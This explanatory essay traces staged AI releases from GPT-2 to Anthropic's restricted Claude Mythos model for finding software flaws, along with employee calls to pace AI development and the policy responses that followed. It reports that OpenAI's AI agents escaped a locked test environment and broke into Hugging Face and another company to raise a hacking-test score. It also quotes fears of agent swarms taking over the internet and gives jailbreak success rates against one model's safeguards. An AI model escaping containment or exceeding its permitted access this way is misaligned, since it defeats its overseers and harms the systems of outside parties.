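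| Date in 2019 | Largest version anyone could download | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | Announced the full model and withheld it |
| May | 355 million | Offered larger versions to outside groups studying misuse and detection |
| 20 August | 774 million | Published a report on the first six months |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Published a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

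In June 2019, before OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained his own copy and would publish it. After talking to OpenAI's staff and others, he decided not to. He thought the copy was probably harmless, but that publishing it would make it harder for laboratories to get into the habit of pausing before a release. The copy also turned out to be weaker than the original.

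Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published a replica of GPT-2 on 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release. It was the same size as the full GPT-2 and took about $50,000 worth of computing. They argued that others could easily do the same, and that researchers needed large models to detect the text such models generated. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. The replica became available about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, and the full original almost nine months after the announcement.

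### What OpenAI learned by waiting

OpenAI and its partners used some of the time to study the dangers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the results. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's articles out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version released in August scored 6.72, and the full model scored 6.91. Most of the gain in credibility had therefore come by August, and withholding the full model after that protected people from very little. A group at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own ideology. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI thought the detector too unreliable to use alone.

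OpenAI also looked for people misusing the versions it had released. It found some discussion of spam and phishing on public forums, mostly by people who didn't understand the technology well, and in November it reported no strong evidence of misuse. This is limited reassurance, because a competent propagandist wouldn't discuss the work on a public forum. That October, a week before OpenAI released the full model, a Harvard student named Max Weiss used GPT-2 to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Medicaid in Idaho and submitted them to a government website. They made up more than half of all the comments, and volunteers couldn't tell them from real ones. Weiss was doing research and withdrew them.

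Many researchers thought OpenAI had withheld the full GPT-2 model for publicity. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear while preventing others from checking its work. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled his response "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues". Journalists had tried the model before most researchers could, and their articles made GPT-2 famous. But OpenAI had said from the start that others could reproduce the full model, which would have undercut an attempt to look uniquely powerful.

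The suspicion of a commercial motive is stronger for OpenAI's next model, GPT-3. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested a billion dollars that July. In 2020 OpenAI didn't release GPT-3's parameters at all, and customers had to apply to use the model through a paid service. OpenAI said openly that it needed the revenue and that the service let it cut off people who misused the model. Brundage, Avin and colleagues had earlier suggested exploring this kind of central service.

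### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Clark and Dario Amodei, who had both worked on the 2018 report and on GPT-2, left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021. Some of the people responsible for Anthropic's decision to hold back a model five years later had also been involved in holding back GPT-2.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026), saying that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic hadn't trained it on security tasks, and the ability had come with better programming and reasoning, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In the few weeks before the announcement, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.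 One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public because other developers would soon have similar models, and some of them might not be careful. Nobody, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model, so the company wanted defenders to have it first. Under this arrangement, called restricted access, only vetted users may run the model. The eleven launch partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain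 important software also got access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software.

For flaws that nobody had fixed yet, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it doesn't reveal the text. If Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash, which would prove that Anthropic knew them in April.

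Outsiders could check some of the company's claims right away. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, looked up the OpenBSD repair and found that the code around it was about 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and of curl, a program for transferring data, who had recently been receiving many good AI-written reports. In Anthropic's own test, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

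The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Mythos Preview. One test, "The Last Ones", was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. The simulated networks had no staff defending them, so this was evidence about weakly defended systems. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen security benchmarks and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the existing trend.

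### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

On 22 May Anthropic published a progress report under the same title. By then Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare had found 400 of these and 1,600 less severe bugs.

The partners were mostly examining their own software. Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where the model rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical severity. Security firms, or occasionally Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. If the rest held up equally well, the model would already have found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. The true number could be lower if the reviewers began with the most convincing findings.

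Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, and that they had patched 75. That is 14% of the flaws reported and about 2% of the projected total.

Anthropic said that many maintainers were still early in the usual 90 days allowed for repairs, and that some had probably patched flaws without announcing it. But it also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, and it was still behind with its disclosures in November.

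A head start protects people only from flaws that are found, and whose fixes are installed, before attackers have an equivalent tool. Mythos Preview made finding flaws fast, which had been the slow part, so the length of the head start now mattered less than the number of people available to write and check fixes. Companies had people to do this work. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing the model. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explained that these businesses were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The companies also run a great deal of open-source software, so even the best-staffed partner relied partly on those volunteers.

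Anthropic's support favoured finding flaws over fixing them. The $100 million in credits could pay for searching for them and, to some extent, for drafting repairs, but organisations could spend only $4 million on people. More money might not have helped much in two months, because a newcomer can't quickly learn an old program well enough to repair it safely. In August Anthropic added a $35 million fund, also in credits, aimed partly at patching.

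Users also have to install a patch once it is written. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, noted that many systems go unpatched for months or years. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, as the Linux developers learned that spring with Dirty Frag. For users who are slow to update, a repaired flaw can be more dangerous than one nobody has noticed. Defenders still had to find these flaws at some point, since attackers would eventually have found them. But when defenders find thousands of flaws and repair only a small share, their head start is worth much less than the number of discoveries suggests.

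### How long the head start lasted

Some partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start began in March. The first rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, appeared almost immediately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both in April, as the source of some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever measured. OpenAI was also vetting security researchers before giving them its less restricted models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

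At the beginning of June, Anthropic expanded the programme to roughly 200 organisations (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). A week later, on 9 June, it released a model of the same class to everyone. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

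The public model, Claude Fable 5, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. According to Anthropic, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on the company's hacking tests. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way round them and found none, though the UK institute made some progress towards one in a short trial. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity classifiers switched off. The public could therefore use a Mythos-class model after nine weeks, but not for most of the uses that had led Anthropic to withhold the first one. Within days, Willison reported that an American export control order had forced Anthropic to switch off both models for all its customers. Both later became available again.

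For defenders, the more important date is when somebody could download a comparable model and run it without a company watching. Safeguards on such an open-weight model are easy to remove, and its developer can't withdraw it. AISI found that the best open-weight models of June performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A long run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's older models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

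In July the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was about to become open-weight. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Four publicly available closed models had also completed it by then, the best of them seven times in ten, but the testers had switched off those models' safeguards. Kimi K3 was much worse than the leading models at the hardest part of hacking. Given 41 known flaws in Chrome's code, it never produced an exploit that let it run any program it chose on the target, while the leading models did this about 20 times.

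Another Chinese company, Z.ai, came closer on 14 August with GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into attacks, it scored 54.4% against 78.0%. Z.ai held back the parameters for about two weeks while selected partners tested the model and the company strengthened the safeguards, a plan that resembled Glasswing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams needed these tools, and that a few closed companies shouldn't control them.

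Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic on 29 September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and none of them worked on the protected Claude models. Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, but anyone with their own copy of GLM-5.3 can remove its safeguards without these techniques.

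The first partners had a head start of about five months, from April to the end of August, over anyone with a good budget for graphics cards. It was somewhat longer for the most difficult attacks, because GLM-5.3 was still behind at those. The 150 organisations that joined in June had a head start of about three months.

Many other defenders had no head start. From 21 August, business customers could run Mythos 5 inside a scanning tool that showed them flaws and suggested patches but did not let them give the model instructions (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Other applicants could get direct access only from 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3 came out, when Anthropic replaced its existing arrangements with a larger verification programme.

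Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Individuals, such as independent researchers, can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. The middle tier, Red Team Access, is for organisations that test systems by attacking them. Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into the highest tier, Specialized Access, and reviews each new organisation for it with the US government. Applicants must prove who they are, describe their work and meet security requirements. Anthropic generally keeps records of how they use the model so it can look for abuse. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police agencies.

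### Publicity, profit and computing power

Critics said Anthropic was seeking publicity by holding back Mythos, as they had said of OpenAI and GPT-2. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* called Anthropic's announcement a move from "OpenAI's early playbook" with "elements of a publicity stunt", but allowed that the caution might be justified. As long as its model was ahead of its rivals', Anthropic had little to lose by building excitement before it was ready to sell. Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to get attention, but he thought the security risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

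The evidence of danger is much better for Claude Mythos than it was for GPT-2. OpenAI was worried about harm that might happen, and its partners looked for evidence of it afterwards. Anthropic already had thousands of software flaws that the model had found, and Mozilla, Cloudflare and the UK government got similar results when they used it themselves. These results answer the charge that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, though the company could still have benefited from the publicity.

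Restricting access also gave Anthropic power over other companies. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying it to let them in. Partners who used up their credits would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million received. Some safeguards on the public model protect Anthropic's business as well as the public. One blocks attempts to train a competing model on Fable 5's answers. Anthropic says a copy might lack safeguards, which proved a real problem with a rival's model, but any company would want to prevent copying. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing. The October programme has published criteria, but Anthropic still decides who meets them.

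Scarce computing power may well have made it easier for Anthropic to delay the model in April, since a company that can't serve a large model to everyone may find it convenient to call the model dangerous. Anthropic was short of computing power in June, when it planned to take Fable 5 out of its subscription plans after two weeks and put it back when it had enough capacity. It had also cut the price to less than half of Mythos Preview's. But the shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic kept the cybersecurity restrictions after releasing the model, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model at the same price, and a hacking request uses no more computing power than any other long task. A company that only wanted to save computing power also wouldn't have given away up to $100 million of it.

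## Public warnings by frontier AI employees

The access restrictions on Claude Mythos covered only one model, and Anthropic and its rivals kept building more powerful ones. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies warned that the world might need a way to slow that work down. By then, people in AI had been publishing appeals about their own field for almost a decade, and most of those appeals had changed very little.

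### Earlier appeals

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, brought AI researchers to Asilomar, where molecular biologists had met in 1975. The researchers drew up 23 principles, including one that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed them, and California's legislature endorsed them the next year. But the principles were not binding, and the companies kept racing.

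In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no major laboratory announced a pause.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a "right to warn". They wanted companies to stop enforcing contracts that forbade criticism, let staff report dangers anonymously, and not punish people who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI had met part of the first demand a few weeks earlier, when it dropped its ban on criticism by former employees after a public outcry. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager.

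In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a call to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reported that 64% of Americans in the institute's poll thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. The United States hasn't adopted the ban, and American companies are still trying to build superintelligence.

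Few signatories of these appeals could have stopped a training run. Altman and Hassabis could have, but the 2017 principles contained no call to stop anything.

### Pacing the Frontier

Frontier AI employees published their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures that day. The count reached 1,171 a day later and 1,324 by the time Willison wrote about the statement in early August.

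Many of the signers were senior, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic; the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and Anthropic; and Anca Dragan, who leads Google's work on AI safety. Jack Clark, who had helped OpenAI hold back GPT-2 in 2019, signed as a co-founder of Anthropic.

They argue that the leading companies believe AI systems may soon automate AI research, doing much of the work of building better systems. Progress might then speed up until people could no longer understand or control the results. They say governments and companies "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to coordinate a slowdown.

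The signers' one request is for the US government to support international work on technical and institutional tools that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't define those tools. Pacing development would presumably require a way to check how fast a company's models are improving, and an agreement about what happens if they improve too fast.

The signatories also don't ask anyone to slow down now, as Stan pointed out. This made the statement easier to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the race to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that people must coordinate to slow it, could sign alongside colleagues who only wanted the option to slow down. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the statement should ideally be uncontroversial, because it would be too late to start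 building the tools for a slowdown once the world needed them.

A mild request can still be useful. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A researcher at Meta may have worried privately for years without knowing whether anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI felt the same, but after July she could look up the names of people there who had signed.

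At least two of the signers' employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsed the statement, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately reply, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* reported that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, also supported the effort.

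The timing probably helped, because a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and reached the internet. They broke into at least two other companies, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face, to try to get a higher score on a hacking test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

### Is competition a good enough reason?

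In the Berg letter of 1974, Berg and his colleagues deferred certain experiments of their own and asked everyone else to do the same. The signers of this 2026 statement asked for the means to slow down together, but did not defer any of their own work.

Their reason is competitive pressure, which Axios describes as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies can each race or slow down. Each would most like to race while its rival slows, and would least like to slow while its rival races. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, so both race, although both would rather have slowed together. An enforceable agreement solves the problem by removing the temptation to race while the other company slows.

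The pressure on AI companies is real. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. But companies seem able to do some things alone. In 2026, OpenAI paused its own model training after the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for weeks while competitors caught up. These were fairly small sacrifices, however. OpenAI was responding to a security emergency, and Anthropic could still train new models while it held one back. Their actions show that a company can withstand a short delay, which isn't much evidence that it could withstand a year-long one.

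Competition also doesn't explain why the signers made no conditional promise. A company that says "we will slow down if the other three do" risks nothing if the others refuse. The employees couldn't bind their companies, but Amodei, who also signed, runs one of those companies. Berg faced a similar problem when Cohen and Boyer overtook his group after he postponed his own experiment. The 1974 letter dealt with it partly by having rivals sign the same promise.

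In September 2026, Amodei argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was playing a growing part in building its successors. He also feared that a swarm of agents that behaved as badly as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but was more capable, could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

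His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei explained that the second needs government support because some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging". He was presumably referring to competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. The first step also answers part of the question about conditional promises. A promise to slow down if others do is worth little unless someone can check whether they have, and evaluators inside the companies could do that. Schulman still wanted companies to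 start designing these mechanisms without waiting for the government, and the legal problem doesn't prevent them from working on ways to verify a slowdown.

The harder objection is that Chinese companies might not join a slowdown. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the risk, if people used the time well, and that a coordinated slowdown could provide that time while the United States kept its lead. But if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the lead survives only if it is longer than the delay. In hacking, the lead may be as short as four to seven months, the gap that the UK's AI Security Institute measured between closed models and open-weight ones, many of them Chinese, in which case a year's delay would erase it.

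This arithmetic is rough. Companies have stronger models than the ones they release, so the true gap may be wider. Followers also learn from leaders, partly by training on the leaders' answers, so they would probably slow down if the leaders did. But an American slowdown of the length Amodei wants looks risky by his own standards unless Chinese companies join it, so the word "international" in the signers' request matters a great deal.

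A company whose only obstacle was competition should also want a strong law, since it would bind rivals equally. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and thought it might even make the release of a dangerous model harder to stop. Hashim writes as a critic, and a company might propose a weak bill because it thinks a strong one can't pass. Even so, the draft is evidence that competitive pressure doesn't fully explain what Anthropic has and hasn't done.

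Amodei also defended his earlier opposition to slowing down. He wrote that a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. This argument is reasonable for research but less persuasive for governance, because people could have started work in 2023 on the tools that the signers said were still missing three years later.

### What it can cost to speak

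Discussing the details of an employer's work with outsiders can be riskier than signing a statement the employer has endorsed. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, covers both sides of the dispute.

According to OpenAI, an investigation found that the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

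The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

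Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. To judge this, outsiders would need to know what the three shared and how OpenAI has treated similar breaches by other staff, and OpenAI has published neither.

Whatever the reason, other employees may become more careful. The three researchers said they feared that the way people had talked about their dismissals, inside and outside the company, had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. California's law may not help in a case like this, because it doesn't protect reports to METR. The dispute also matters for Amodei's plan, which relies on outside evaluators learning what goes on inside a company. Even with full access, evaluators may learn less if employees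 are afraid to answer their questions.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, two months after the statement, President Trump signed a safety accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). However, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

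*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, lists the dates set when officials met the companies on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. The companies are also to announce by then how they will set up controls that keep models from getting into digital systems "in unexpected ways". They must have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

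An auditor arriving at the end of the year might eventually give the signers some of what they wanted, since controlling an industry's pace requires reliable information about it. But none of the commitments Reuters lists would limit how fast a company improves its models, and the companies have agreed only to aim for some of them.

### The bills in Congress

Congress moved more slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026) compared the three most serious proposals on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

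| Proposal | Who would test the models | Power over releases | Limits on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block a model | The government could cap how fast capabilities grow, or what companies put into developing models |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | A company would need approval before release | None directly |
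| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards | None directly |

Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act as the first bill to deal with pacing directly. It would let the government's AI testing centre require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which they think would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for harm when their models take unintended actions against other people.

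The draft bill's main weakness is timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Amodei feared swarms within the next 6 to 12 months. The draft has only one Republican backer, Maloy. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next one.

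### Did the statement influence any of this?

The clearest political response came from Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, who supported the statement by name a week after it appeared and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026). But he also cited the escaped models as proof that such rules were necessary, and he isn't one of the sponsors Hashim and colleagues name.

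On 16 September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to pass AI legislation urgently. Their request followed the Hugging Face attacks and later warnings from "leaders and researchers at prominent AI companies" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). These warnings very likely include the July statement, though the press release doesn't name it, and probably Amodei's essay, published four days before the request. By then the leaders of several other large companies had joined the call for a slowdown (Gibson, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, 2026).

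Beyer and Jacobs both signed that letter, and less than three months later they put limits on pace into the SAFE AI Act. This is the best case for the statement's influence, because the timing fits, the idea is similar, and the letter referred to warnings from AI researchers. However, the passages that Hashim and colleagues quote refer to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which is not the wording of the employees' statement. Nobody has produced a sponsor's account, an early draft or any other document that connects the two. The FRONTIER Act, at least in its original form, can't owe much to the statement, because Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July.

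There is no evidence that the statement shaped the White House accord either. The promise to keep models out of systems they aren't supposed to enter seems to be a response to the Hugging Face breach, which would have alarmed officials even without the statement. Altman had also been talking to White House officials about the need to slow down, so company leaders may have had more effect in private than their employees had in public. There is no public record of what officials concluded from those conversations.

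The signers' request for an international effort has had the least visible result. Neither the commitments that Reuters lists nor the three bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, would start one.

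## Whether the older cases are a good guide to AI

People often bring up the 1975 Asilomar conference when they talk about slowing AI down. *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, October 2026) asks whether AI leaders could follow the biologists' example. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* describes people asking "Is this another Asilomar moment?" about one powerful technology after another. In Michigan Public (2025), Luis Campos, a historian who helped organise the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, calls the conference a "mythical sort of event" that "gets invoked in all these different ways".

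Most of these comparisons depend on a short argument:

- Early practitioners of dangerous technologies sometimes shaped the rules that came later.
- Frontier AI researchers are in a similar position.
- So what frontier AI researchers do now can shape the later rules for AI.

The older cases support the claim about early practitioners, as long as the word "sometimes" stays in it. The NIH turned the Asilomar statement into guidelines, but the hackers' code had almost no effect on the 1986 hacking law. The conclusion about AI is just as modest, so a loose similarity would be enough to support it. But people who cite Asilomar usually want a stronger conclusion, such as that a voluntary pause would work for AI. That conclusion requires AI to resemble recombinant DNA in whatever made the 1974 pause work, and people disagree about whether it does.

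### Is an AI capability like a software flaw?

Many AI researchers borrowed from computer security before they looked to biology for guidance. Shevlane and Dafoe traced this through the 2019 argument over text generators. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model for writing fake news, and published the code for building it. The team argued that malicious people could easily make their own and that defenders needed something to study. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, at first called GPT-2 harmless. When his own team released a similar model, he accepted that such models were dangerous but compared them to security research and argued that the danger was a reason to share them. Aaron Gokaslan, who had copied GPT-2, criticised OpenAI for waiting several months when the usual delay for a software flaw was about one month.

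Shevlane and Dafoe thought these researchers had adopted computer security's conclusions without checking whether its assumptions held for AI. The table applies their questions to a flaw in a web server program and to voice cloning, which criminals had recently used to imitate a company's chief executive by phone.

| Question | A flaw in a server program | Voice cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Quite possibly, because finding a flaw is usually easier than making a scientific discovery | Few swindlers could invent the method, though a hostile state might |
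| Could they use it after publication? | Easily, if somebody publishes a working exploit | Easily, if somebody publishes a trained model; with only a paper, they would have to build one |
| Would defenders know anyway? | Often not, because programs have many hidden flaws | Probably, because the danger is obvious once the technique exists |
| Is there a good fix? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Only partial ones, because people reasonably trust voices they know |
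| Can the fix reach everyone? | Often, through automatic updates | Slowly, because every company and family would have to change its habits |

Detection software doesn't solve the problem with voices. Someone would have to monitor telephone calls, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms about ordinary callers. Detectors can also help forgers. Grover's makers found that when they discarded the articles their own detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many of them.

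Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They weighed only security, so the other benefits of open research could still justify publication. They also rejected the excuse that somebody else will publish soon, and said a researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is good advice, but a company that follows it alone can still lose ground to one that doesn't.

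### What the AI systems of 2026 change

In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe could contrast hacking, which attacks code, with AI misuse, which mostly exploits people's habits. The contrast doesn't hold for finding and exploiting software flaws, the ability that led Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. Programmers can patch each flaw such a model finds, so on the fourth question in the table this ability looks more like a software flaw than like voice cloning.

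But patching a flaw doesn't remove the model's ability to look for others. Computer security's advantage has also shrunk, because models find flaws faster than maintainers can write fixes.

AI has also made it easier for attackers to find software flaws and exploit published ones. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the cost of generating scientific ideas is approaching zero while physical tests stay expensive. It therefore expects the fastest progress in fields where a computer can check the results. The paper is about legitimate science, but the same reasoning applies to attackers. A hacker's model can test an exploit on a computer, whereas someone with a model's idea for a more dangerous virus still has to grow the virus and test it on animals.

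For software, this changes who gains from publication. Many novices who once couldn't have used a report of a flaw can now have a model write the exploit, and some skilled people who once needed the report can have a model find the flaw. Withholding the details therefore does less to stop skilled attackers than it used to, and stops novices only until they have equally good models. For viruses, withholding laboratory methods still makes sense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

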